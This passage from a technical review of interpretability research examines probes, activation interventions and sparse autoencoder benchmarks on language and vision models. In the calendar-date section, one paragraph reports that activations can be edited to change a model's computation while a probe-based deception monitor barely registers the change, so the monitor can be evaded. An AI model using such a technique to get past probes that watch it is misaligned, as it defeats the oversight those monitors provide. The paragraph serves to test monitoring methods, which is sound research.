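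A very large penalty causes a different problem. Once λ/n is much larger than every variance, the weights are proportional to the covariances. Emneby and colleagues point out that an irrelevant direction then gets no weight however much it varies, but this is exactly true only with unlimited data. With finite data it has some covariance by chance. Their most variable Llama component has a variance of 25,570, so its chance covariance is typically about 160/89, or 1.8, which is more than the useful direction's covariance in the example. At λ = 10,000, the component's weight is still only 0.00007, because its covariance is divided by its own large variance. Chance covariance may explain why, at the highest penalties, the ridge direction turned away from DAS again on Llama but not on Mess3, where there is no sampling noise.

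### Reading a variable and changing it

On Llama, the least-squares probe overfits in the ordinary way. When Emneby and colleagues fitted it on 80% of the prompts, its loss was 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest. That is close to the increase by a factor of about 7.7 that standard theory predicts for a probe with 4,096 weights and 6,400 examples. The ridge probe's loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28, so a researcher who tested both probes on new people would have preferred the ridge probe anyway.

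That check fails on Mess3. The least-squares probe had a lower loss on held-out sequences than the ridge probe (0.00043 compared with 0.0049), yet edits with the least-squares probe did nothing. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, chose their ridge penalties by held-out decoding. On Mess3, this method would have favoured the least-squares probe, which cannot steer the model.

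In the Mess3 least-squares probe, 91.5% of the squared weight lies on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. Emneby and colleagues don't say why this direction covaries with the beliefs, but rounding error is one possible cause. The network's last normalisation step subtracts the average of the 64 entries, which leaves one direction with no variation apart from rounding, and a standard deviation of one billionth is small enough to be rounding error. Even a weight in the thousands on this direction would change the probe's reading by only millionths, but it would still dominate the edit.

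The least-squares probe is a reasonable choice for only reading beliefs, but the weights that best read a variable don't necessarily show how to change it. Suppose one channel carries a signal plus noise and another carries the same noise alone. The best reading is the first channel minus the second, so the second gets a weight of −1 although it contains no signal. An edit along those weights would change both channels, but a real change in the signal would affect only the first. Haufe and colleagues warned neuroscientists about such weights in 2014, but could not test the weights by intervention.

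The Mess3 result is strong evidence about fitting methods but weaker evidence that the network uses beliefs. The edits come just before the network's output step, and in Mess3 the next-token probabilities determine the belief. An edit that sets the right belief there also sets the right prediction. The low losses therefore show that ridge regression and DAS found what the output step uses, but they don't show whether earlier layers compute with beliefs.

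### Choosing the penalty by its effect

Emneby and colleagues recommend trying a range of penalties and keeping the one with the lowest intervention loss. In their main experiments, they used the same data to choose the ridge penalty, train DAS and compute the reported losses, so both losses are probably somewhat too low. DAS has more room to overfit, because on Llama it adjusts 4,096 numbers, while the ridge probe is only chosen from a dozen candidates. Fitting on half of the people and testing on the other half would solve this.

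Splitting the data does not help if the researcher has chosen the wrong variable, because a sweep returns a best penalty for any variable, whether or not the network uses it. For example, in the comparison network that stores only a − b, a probe for a has the same direction at every penalty, so no penalty would make an interchange along that direction have the effect that swapping a should have. Ridge regression fixes a fault in the fitting, so if the loss is still high after a careful sweep, the other explanations become more likely.

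DAS isn't a perfect reference either. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared the effect of learned directions with that of copying the whole activation at the same place, which involves no training. Directions that DAS had trained to maximize the probability of the source's answer often changed the output more than copying the whole activation did. In one test with movie reviews, a direction near the output of the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B had three times the effect of copying the whole activation.

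Copying part of an activation can change the output more than copying all of it, if the rest has the opposite effect. Suppose that switching from the base input to the source input changes the activation by (1, 0), and that the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Copying everything raises the output by 1. Copying only the component along the direction (0.92, 0.38) raises it by 1.21, because the edit also changes the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the network's own effect instead of training it to produce the largest effect.

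The DAS direction for birth years is trained to produce a particular decade, which should limit overshooting. But that decade is the source's true one, even when the model would get it wrong. In those cases, training rewards a direction that corrects the model's mistake, which copying the source's whole activation would not do. DAS could therefore in principle get a lower loss than a perfect transfer of the model's own information.

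Emneby and colleagues say they limit the risk of unnatural activations by copying only values that the source really has. However, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can still fail. The learned direction can combine two parts, one that varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and one that affects the output but normally doesn't vary. Copying a natural value along the combined direction then activates the normally constant part.

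The agreement with ridge regression makes this failure less likely for birth years. The failure is most effective when the two parts of the combined direction have equal weight. A ridge probe would give almost no weight to the constant part, so the combined direction would then lie at least about 45° from the ridge direction. The DAS direction lies 26° from it. Still, about 20% of the DAS direction's squared length lies outside the ridge direction, and some of that could come from a milder form of the same failure.

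### True years and stated years

Heinzerling and Inui used the same kind of data as Emneby and colleagues, but fitted their regression to the birth year the model gave when asked, right or wrong, instead of the year in Wikidata. These targets differ whenever the model gives the wrong year, which is common for models of this size. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3 8B gave the exact birth year for 66 to 72% of people, depending on the prompt, Mistral 7B for 73 to 75%, and Qwen2.5 7B for only 33 to 41%. They removed the people each model got wrong before looking for a birth-year direction.

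Probes can decode both the true value and the value a model states from the same activation. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions and selected a set in which half of the model's answers were wrong. Probes recovered the first digit of the model's answer with about 92% accuracy, and other probes trained on the first digit of the correct sum also exceeded 90%. Comparing such probes' outputs detected most of the model's mistakes.

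A probe for the correct sum might do the addition itself, since the activation also contains the numbers being added. Sun and colleagues found that probes could read those numbers by layer 5 but could recover the correct sum only in much later layers, which suggests that the model had done at least part of the addition. They think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the answer. The type of probe also mattered. A linear probe that treated the digit as a number failed at every layer, while one that read it as an angle on a circle worked well.

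*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model ranks correct answers to factual questions above wrong ones. A linear classifier on the model's internal activations ranked them better than any score based on its output probabilities. The relative gap averaged 40% across three models, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A probe for the truth can therefore find information that the model's answers don't reflect.

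Conversely, *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that probes trained on true and false statements may track what the model believes, which would explain why they work less well on the model's own wrong answers.

For birth years, fitting the probe to the true year probably does little harm if the model's mistakes are fairly random, because they mainly add noise. The harm comes from using the true year in the intervention loss. Suppose a source person was born in the 1980s but the model would output the 1960s. Even a perfect transfer of the model's information then gives an expected decade of 6 and a loss of (6 − 8)² = 4.

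### The half that remains

Halving the loss to about 7 doesn't by itself show that the source's birth year reached the output, because merely erasing the birth year could also halve it. Suppose that the pairs of people are random and that the unedited model knows every decade. The base's decade and the source's then vary independently, so the loss without an edit is twice the variance of the birth decades. That loss is 13.7, which implies a variance of about 6.9. If an edit erased the birth year, so that the model gave the average decade for everyone, the loss would equal that variance, which is between the results for ridge regression and DAS.

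Emneby and colleagues also plotted the change in each output against the change expected from the true decades, and the points for ridge regression and DAS slope upwards. Erasing the year would produce an upward slope too, of about one half, because outputs for people born early in the century would rise to the average and outputs for people born late would fall to it.

Heinzerling and Inui's results make pure erasure unlikely. When they pushed the activation for the philosopher Karl Popper progressively further along one birth-year direction, Llama 2 13B's answer changed from the correct 1902 to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and 2012. A simple check for Llama-2-7B would be to keep the base person fixed, vary the source and see how closely the output follows it.

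If some of the source's birth year gets through, the remaining loss could have at least three causes. One is that the model has the facts wrong. The ridge probe's held-out loss of 0.28 means that 28% of the variance in true birth years is not linearly readable at layer 8, so wrong facts could explain roughly 2 of the remaining 7 squared decades. The share would be larger if the model uses less of the information in its answers than the probe does.

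Another possible cause is that the model uses a different variable. Heinzerling and Inui measured how strongly their edits changed the targeted property and other properties, such as population or longitude. In Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for targeted properties and 0.53 for the others. They suggest that this model may store a general scale from small to large and turn it into a year or a population depending on the context. In the 13B model, the correlations were further apart, at 0.85 and 0.58.

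The variable could also be coarser than a year. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that knowing which of three eras a historical figure belongs to explains 80% of the variance in their year of death. The people Emneby and colleagues studied were all born in one century, but a similar shortcut is possible. If births were spread evenly over the century, knowing only which half someone was born in would explain 75% of the variance in birth year, slightly more than the ridge probe's held-out 72%.

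Gurnee and Tegmark raised this concern about their own probes, which could be adding up simpler features that the model actually uses. When they left a whole decade of songs, films and books out of the training data, the error of their Llama-2-7B probe on that decade rose only from 0.147 to 0.158, where 0.5 is chance. The model therefore seems to represent the order of decades and not just separate categories, although this result doesn't show which distinctions affect its answers.

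The edit may also have been incomplete, and there is good evidence for this. Emneby and colleagues changed one direction, at one token, in one layer. Heinzerling and Inui needed three dimensions to reach 80% of their best R² for birth years in Llama 2 7B, and six to reach 95%. Their edits covered five layers and up to four tokens, partly because later layers can compensate for a change in a single layer.

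*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) found that the release years of songs, films and books lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions of Llama-2-7B's activations. Adding points from a three-dimensional version of the curve steered the model towards chosen years, most effectively at layers 8 and 14. If birth years lie on a similar curve, replacing one coordinate moves the activation off the curve rather than along it to the source's year.

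An experiment with the following steps could separate these explanations:

1. Fit the directions and choose the penalty on half of the people, and use the other half for everything else.
2. Record the unedited model's expected decade for every source person, and measure the loss against this stated decade as well as the true one.
3. Copy the source's whole activation at the same token and layer, then at all the tokens of the name and over several layers.
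4. Copy one birth-year direction, then three, then six, and compare each result with copying the whole activation.
5. Repeat the swaps with pairs for which birth year and a rival variable predict different changes. The year a person's career began is a good candidate, because Heinzerling and Inui could also edit it in Llama 2 13B, and people born in the same year can start their careers decades apart.

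If factual errors are responsible, the loss for the single direction will almost disappear when measured against the stated decade. If the edit is incomplete, the single direction will miss the stated decade too, but adding birth-year directions, tokens or layers will remove the loss. If the model uses another variable, the output will follow that variable when it disagrees with the stated decade, even though copying the whole activation reproduces the stated decade. More than one cause may contribute, and the drop in loss at each step would then give a rough estimate of each cause's share.

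## Sparse autoencoder features scored against a chosen list

In every method so far, researchers chose a variable, such as disc colour, energy or birth year, and then fitted a probe or an edit to it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained without a chosen variable. It splits activations into thousands of features, each active on only a few inputs, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to. But a common test of whether the autoencoder has worked still relies on chosen variables, because it compares the autoencoder's features with a list of features it should have found.

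### Splitting activations without labels

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Here b is a constant, and d₁ to d_m are directions that stay the same for every input. Researchers call the whole set of directions a dictionary. The numbers f₁ to f_m are the activities of the features on this particular input. The autoencoder computes each one as a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant, and sets negative results to zero. There are usually many more features than entries in x. Training minimises

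(squared error of the approximation) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second pushes most of the activities to zero. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activities for each input.

Sparse autoencoders rely on the hypothesis that a network's activations are sums of directions for separate concepts, only a few of which are present at a time. If that is true, a sparse approximation might recover those directions. But the training objective measures only reconstruction and sparsity, so a different set of directions could score just as well. Nobody knows the true list of concepts for a real language model, so evaluators have to choose one.

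### Lists of board properties

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained autoencoders on Othello-GPT and on a similar network that predicts chess moves. Their list for Othello had 128 properties, one for a black disc and one for a white disc on each of the 64 squares. Their list for chess had 768, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each square.

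They counted a feature as "on" when its activity exceeded a set fraction of its maximum, and compared it with a property using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's "on" cases in which the property holds. Recall is the share of the property's cases in which the feature is on. They then calculated two metrics:

- **Coverage:** for each property, take the F1 of the best-matching feature, then average over the list.
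- **Board reconstruction:** use 1,000 games to find every feature with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. In 1,000 other games, predict a property whenever any of its features is on, and calculate the F1 of the predicted board.

The table gives their best scores.

| Game and metric | Autoencoder, untrained network | Autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
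| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

These scores depend on the labels. Suppose a feature is on exactly when a certain square holds a disc of the player about to move. In 400 positions where the square is occupied, 100 for each combination of disc colour and turn, the feature is on in 200. The disc is black in 100 of those 200, and there are 200 black discs in total, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5 for the label "black disc". They are all 1.0 for "my disc". Adding positions where the square is empty doesn't change these scores, because the feature is off and neither label applies.

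A cruder feature that is on whenever the square is occupied does better on "black disc", with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which give an F1 of 0.67. Coverage would therefore rank the crude feature above a perfect detector of the variable the network uses. Board reconstruction would exclude both, since neither reaches a precision of 0.95.

Karvonen and colleagues found that their features usually encoded discs relative to the player to move, like the mine/yours directions that linear probes find. They avoided the problem by using only activations from just before White's move, when "my disc" and "white disc" mean the same thing. This makes the scores fair to either encoding, but they can't be used to distinguish between the two.

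Colour labels therefore can't explain the low Othello coverage of 0.52. The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that many features may instead represent common arrangements of several discs. Such a feature is precise about each disc, but it is off in most positions where any one of them is present. This low recall lowers coverage, while reconstruction can combine many such features. The autoencoder seems to represent most of the board, but its features divide the board differently from the chosen list. The 0.52 is also close to a trivial baseline, since a feature that is always on scores 0.4 for a square that holds a white disc a quarter of the time.

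Later work has made these metrics look less useful for choosing between autoencoders. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced a type of autoencoder that must also approximate activations using only the first part of its dictionary, which encourages it to put general concepts there. Its scores on the chess network were not clearly better or worse than those of four older types, except that they fell when 150 or more features were active at once.

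*From States to Dynamics* used the same metrics on Othello-GPT with the labels "mine", "blank" and "theirs". Eight types of autoencoder with roughly 180 to 260 active features had reconstruction scores from 0.464 to 0.938. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the chess result, where the similar peak scores mostly came from sparser dictionaries. Coverage in this version can't exceed 128/192, or 0.667, so a coverage score below 1 doesn't by itself show that an autoencoder failed.

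### Variables from a known circuit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, took their list of variables from a language model, GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced the circuit that does this. The three variables are the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first.

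They tested the list before using it, which most evaluators don't do. For each value, such as "Mary is the name that appears once", they averaged the activations over all matching sentences and subtracted the overall average. This gave a supervised dictionary with one direction per value. To replace Mary with another name, they subtracted Mary's direction and added the other name's. In over 80% of cases, the model then predicted the same next word as when they swapped in real activations from the corresponding sentence. This is good evidence that the three variables describe what the circuit uses, although for the repeated name, the model often predicted the same word without any edit.

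The autoencoders did worse. With those trained only on sentences of this kind, editing up to six features could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that appears once. Those trained on general web text often required editing 32 or more features, and they controlled the model about as well as an autoencoder trained on the task sentences with its directions frozen at random values.

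Two of the failures have different causes. At one location, the name that appears once and the name that is repeated affect the output about equally, but the autoencoders found features for many of the single names and few of the repeated ones. The directions for the single names were slightly longer there. When Makelov and colleagues shortened them, features for the repeated names began to appear. The autoencoders had missed a variable that the model uses, so the fault was in the autoencoders.

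The order of the names has only two values, but the autoencoders split it into ten or more features, each active on a small set of sentences with no obvious theme. A feature that is active on a tenth of the sentences with one order and on none with the other has an F1 of only 0.18. In a simplified simulation, an autoencoder with many random features had a lower training loss than one with just the two expected features. The training objective may therefore favor splitting, and a low F1 doesn't mean that the order is missing.

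### Features planted by construction

With a real network, a low score could mean that the list is wrong. Synthetic data removes this possibility because the researcher makes each activation by adding up known directions. If the autoencoder doesn't find one of them, it has missed something that is in the data.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made each activation by adding about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and sparsity. When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other modern types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. One of them, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

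In a more realistic setting, some features were far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones. These are real misses, but some matter more than others. With the frequencies used here, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An autoencoder can therefore capture most of the feature activity while missing most of the listed features, including a rare one that someone is looking for.

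*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features form hierarchies, so a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. The test scores autoencoders in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average cosine between learned and true directions, with each learned direction paired with a different true one to make that average as high as possible. The F1 score measures how well each learned feature predicts when its closest true feature is active.

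The best type of sparse autoencoder, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Supervised linear probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the information was available in the activations. Another type, Matching Pursuit, approximated the activations most accurately but had poor F1 and MCC scores. When the researchers crowded the features into fewer dimensions, its approximations improved while its features got worse, because it used accidental overlaps between the true directions. Nobody can calculate F1 or MCC in this way on a real language model, so the same change might have looked like an improvement there.

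The benchmark's autoencoders had only 4,096 features for 16,384 true ones, which rewarded them for blending several true features into one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend this as realistic, because they expect autoencoders for language models to be too small as well. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how they are related, so they had to guess. Those guesses may affect the ranking, since Matryoshka came first here but was among the three types that recovered under 10% in Korznikov and colleagues' test. When an autoencoder misses a feature in synthetic data, the failure is clearly in the autoencoder, but the miss is little evidence about whether real networks are built from such features.

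### Scores for random and perfect dictionaries

Another way to check a benchmark is to test it on an autoencoder whose quality is already known. Korznikov and colleagues did this with restricted autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one version, every feature direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Written descriptions of this version's features predicted their activity with a score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. For detecting listed concepts, such as a person's profession, with a single feature, the restricted version scored 0.69 and the normal one 0.72. For editing facts, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72.

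That version is less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so training can still align a direction with a true feature far better than chance would.

Training made more difference in a stricter test, which froze the directions completely. Frozen directions explained 58% of the variance and scored around 0.6 on editing facts, while trained ones explained 85% and scored about 0.73. However, both scored 0.70 on the list of concepts at one level of sparsity. The researchers attribute this to chance matches between concepts and some of the tens of thousands of features. A high score on a list of concepts is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's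 own features.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested a perfect dictionary made from the true features of synthetic data. One popular score, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears after deleting the features most associated with gender. On a synthetic version of this test, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

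Scoring autoencoders by how well a few of their features detect concepts was more reliable. For some tasks, the autoencoders' rankings by this score and by MCC had a correlation of 0.87. But on the simplest tasks, almost every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the score couldn't distinguish good autoencoders from mediocre ones.

Chanin also allowed for the possibility that the items on a list don't match the features one to one. A model might represent "the letter L", for example, with two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. If a tenth of the Ls in a text are capitals, a perfect feature for capital L has an F1 of 0.18 for "the letter L". A probe that can combine several features would not have this problem.

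### Dictionaries of different sizes

A list also assumes a level of detail. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured the change in error. Some features reduced the error, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. Other features mostly repeated, in a different form, what the smaller dictionary already had.

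They illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary has six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and needs two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and needs only one. The sparsity penalty favours the combined features, although they contain no additional information.

Coverage would be higher for whichever dictionary matches the list. If all nine combinations are equally common, the "blue square" feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3 for "blue", so its F1 is 0.5. The "blue" feature has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1 for "blue square", so its F1 is also 0.5. Each dictionary scores 1.0 on its own list and 0.5 on the other's.

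A metric like board reconstruction, by contrast, favours finer features. It could recover "blue" perfectly by combining the three features for blue shapes, but a "blue" feature is not precise enough to predict "blue square". This bias fits the high reconstruction and low coverage in the board games.

Features in large dictionaries trained on real models also break down into simpler parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The parts it found across the dictionary resembled the features of smaller dictionaries but accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the large dictionary's features are not simply sums of these parts.

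Autoencoders of the same size can still learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that only 30% of the features were shared. They recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than as a list of what the model truly uses.

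This evidence makes it risky to treat any one dictionary as the network's own list of variables, but it doesn't show that no such list exists. Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data had a correct list by construction, and most autoencoders still missed it. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

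### The case for keeping the lists

Makelov and colleagues concede that a chosen list risks "judging a fish by its ability to climb a tree". They defend using one because people want to understand and control models in terms of variables that make sense to them, such as who receives the book. If people can't use a dictionary to change the recipient, it is less useful for that purpose, whatever else it represents. This is a good argument for measuring usefulness with such a list, but it doesn't justify treating a low score as proof that the dictionary misrepresents the network.

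They also made their tests less dependent on the list. For F1, they accepted combinations of variables and groups of names as possible meanings of a feature. In the editing test, they searched each sentence separately for the few features that would bring the activation closest to the desired one, without asking what those features meant. A dictionary that divides the information differently from the list can still pass this test if a small edit works.

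Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics depend on researchers' preconceptions, but argue that the metrics still reveal differences that accuracy and sparsity miss. Their autoencoders with 8,192 features looked no better on accuracy and sparsity than those with 4,096, but scored higher on the board metrics. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend tests on synthetic data as a minimum requirement, because an autoencoder that fails when the features are directions the researcher put there is unlikely to work on a language model. They intend their benchmark to complement tests on real models.

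The critics mostly want better benchmarks too. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm" and suggest requiring new SAE types to beat the frozen versions by a clear margin. Chanin thinks the problem is solvable and recommends larger, more varied sets of tasks. The most reliable score in that audit used 113 datasets, while the score for spurious correlation removal used two.

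For real networks, scoring the same dictionary against rival lists would also help. In Othello, evaluators could use positions from both players' turns and calculate F1 for colours and for owners. A feature that scores 0.5 on "black disc" and 1.0 on "my disc" follows ownership, so its low colour score is not a failure, though only a causal test can show that the network uses ownership. If a feature scores badly on both, the autoencoder may have split or blended the variables, or evaluators may not have tried the right list yet.

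## Calendar dates: finding the variable a language model uses

When a chosen variable fails, researchers need a way to find the one the network uses. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, looked for it in language models that answer questions such as how many days lie between March 5 and June 10. A probe could read the day of the year almost perfectly from the models' activations. Deleting the probe's directions had no effect on the answers, but deleting four other directions destroyed them. The study is good evidence that the most readable directions can differ from the ones the answers depend on. It doesn't establish which variable the models use, because its method doesn't produce a candidate. Establishing that requires swapping activations between date problems for which rival variables predict different answers.

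### Two deletions

The study covers two sizes each of the language models Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. It focuses on Gemma 2 2B, which answers 42% of the date questions correctly. The probe treats the year as a circle, so that December 31 is next to January 1, and predicts the sine and cosine of each day's angle. The probe's R² is 0.99 at the second of the model's 26 layers.

To delete part of an activation h, Fadnavis and colleagues subtracted its component in a small subspace:

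h′ = h − WᵀWh

The rows of W are perpendicular directions of length 1. For the first test, the researchers took these directions from the probe. For the second, they kept the model fixed and trained W so that the deletion would make the correct answer as unlikely as possible. They also tried several other deletions at the same layer.

| Deleted part | Dimensions | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
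|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 4 | 0.04 |
| Probe for the day of the year | 4 | 0.6 |
| LEACE, which removes linearly readable information about the date | 4 | −1.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder features most correlated with the date | 50 | 11.5 |
| Mean projection, which removes differences between the dates' average activations | 4 | 18.5 |
| Four largest principal components | 4 | 18.5 |
| Trained subspace | 4 | 42.0 |

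The trained subspace worked about as well in the other models. Deleting it lowered accuracy from 44% to 0% in the smaller Qwen model, from 51% to 0% in the larger one, and from 51% to 6% in Gemma 2 9B. Random deletions lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

The trained subspace and the probe's subspace were about 88° apart, as two random subspaces of that size would be. Probes at all 26 layers, nonlinear probes, and probes for the month gave similar angles. Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that the models compute with directions that probes generally miss.

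### What the failed deletion shows

Deleting a probe's directions doesn't necessarily remove the variable. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that deleting a probe direction affected accuracy more than deleting any of 200 random directions, but didn't erase the variable. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the probe's target could still be fully decoded from the remaining directions after a similar deletion, and the paper calls its deletion result "uninterpretable rather than negative".

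The LEACE result is stronger evidence, since LEACE targets everything a linear probe could read. But the location of the edit also matters. The paper edits the "pre-token position", apparently the last position before the answer. If so, later layers could still read both dates from the words where they appear, and deleting a date from the final position in an early layer would do little harm. The paper's results fit this explanation, because the attention heads that most affected the answer were in layers 11 and 12.

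The probe may also have been fitted badly, as it was for birth years in Llama-2-7B. Here, the probe's subspace holds only about 3% of an activation's length, less than the 4% in a random subspace, as we would expect if the probe favours directions in which activations vary little. The paper's split-sample checks used a ridge penalty of 1 for 2,190 prompts. Per prompt, this is about 2,700 times weaker than the penalty that gave the best steering for birth years, although the two models' activations may differ in scale.

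A heavier penalty moves a ridge probe towards the directions in which average activations differ between dates. Mean projection targets dates by deleting directions of this kind, and it reduced performance by 18.5 points. A sweep of penalties might therefore have found a ridge probe whose directions also caused considerable damage when deleted.

The mean projection result also counts against using the angle as a test. The mean projection subspace was 87° from the trained one, and the principal components were at almost the same angle, but deleting either of these reduced the model's accuracy by nearly half. In 2,304 dimensions, two subspaces can be almost perpendicular on average and still both affect the output.

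The probe's high R² isn't much evidence of learning either. In the language model Pythia 1.4B, the same kind of probe scored 0.956 before the model was trained and 0.998 after training. The date is in the prompt, and even random weights preserve much of that information.

### What the four directions may carry

The size of the damage suggests that the trained deletion does more than remove a date. A model that had lost the dates but still gave a number of days could guess evenly among 365 possible durations, for a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9. In Gemma 2 2B, the deletion raised the loss by 69, dividing the correct answer's probability by about 10³⁰. The paper also reports that none of the model's outputs began with a number after the deletion.

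At the layer of the edit, the features closest to the subspace respond to forms of "to be", and the prompts end in "is". This also suggests that the subspace might carry a signal that a duration question is ending and an answer is due, rather than the dates or the duration.

The signal isn't a general one for producing numbers, because the same deletion left accuracy at 100% on 80 addition prompts and 80 counting prompts. It lowered accuracy by 10 points on prompts about removing some items from a set, a drop that Fadnavis and colleagues attribute to a shared computation of differences. On date questions with different wording, it lowered accuracy from 17.5% to 8.5%. These results make it likely that the four directions are fairly specific to date questions, but they don't show that the directions contain the value of any date.

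The random deletions are a weaker control than they seem, because the trained subspace holds about 19% of an activation's length, nearly five times as much as a random subspace does. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a stricter control that draws random directions according to how much the activations vary along each. This control is uninformative when a few entries of the activations account for most of the variance, so researchers may have to rescale the activations first.

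It is also unclear whether there is one special subspace. Five training runs with four dimensions found similar subspaces in Gemma 2 2B. In the smaller Qwen model, however, the twelve-dimensional subspace did not contain the four-dimensional one. The average cosine between them was 0.45, and no matched pair of directions had a cosine above 0.95, so the search seems to have found more than one way to disrupt the model's answer.

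Fadnavis and colleagues report the same separation for single-digit addition, but they call their evidence from tasks other than calendar dates preliminary. They used only 25 addition prompts. A linear probe with 2,304 weights can fit almost any labels on 25 examples, so its R² of 1.0 means little unless it comes from held-out prompts.

They also warn against relying on probes to monitor a model for deception. In one test, they edited activations to shift the component in the trained subspace by the equivalent of 71 days, while the probe's error stayed below 6. Someone who can edit activations could therefore evade such a monitor. But on ordinary inputs, a monitor only needs a reliable correlation, which can exist along directions the model doesn't use.

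### Counting objects in images

Huang and Chang also found readable information that a vision network didn't use, but they made different edits. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between 1 and 10 black shapes in an image, using 100 images for each number. The network divides an image into patches and gives each one its own activation. An extra position, called CLS, collects information from the patches and produces the answer.

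Huang and Chang replaced the entire activation of a patch or the CLS token with the activation from another image. The table compares the effect of these swaps with what probes could decode.

| Position and depth | Can a probe read the count? | Does a swap change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object patch, middle layers | poorly | yes |
| Object patch, final layers | over 90% accuracy | no |
| CLS, middle layers | about 90% accuracy | no |
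| CLS, final layers | about 90% accuracy | yes |

Swapping whole activations is a stricter test of whether a location matters than deleting four directions, which leaves all the others in place. If the answer stays the same after the whole activation at a location is replaced, no encoding of the count there can be affecting the answer. However, a whole-activation swap can't identify which directions or variable are responsible for a change.

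In the final layers, the result for object patches follows partly from the design, because nothing in a patch can reach CLS after the last attention step. In the middle layers, the count is already readable in CLS, but replacing it there makes no difference. Huang and Chang suggest that this is because the patches are still sending information to CLS. Something similar could explain why deleting a date at the final position of a prompt had no effect so early in the language model.

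Their swaps with three and four objects also let us compare two variables. A patch in the middle layers might hold its image's total count, or it might only indicate that there is one more object elsewhere. In the second case, the answer should be one more than the number of objects at the positions that are now filled.

| Image the patches came from | Patches copied | Prediction, total count | Prediction, one more object | Highest answer reached |
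|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 objects | rectangle | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 objects | rectangle and one square | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 objects | two squares | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 objects | rectangle | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 objects | rectangle and one square | 4 | 3 | 3 |
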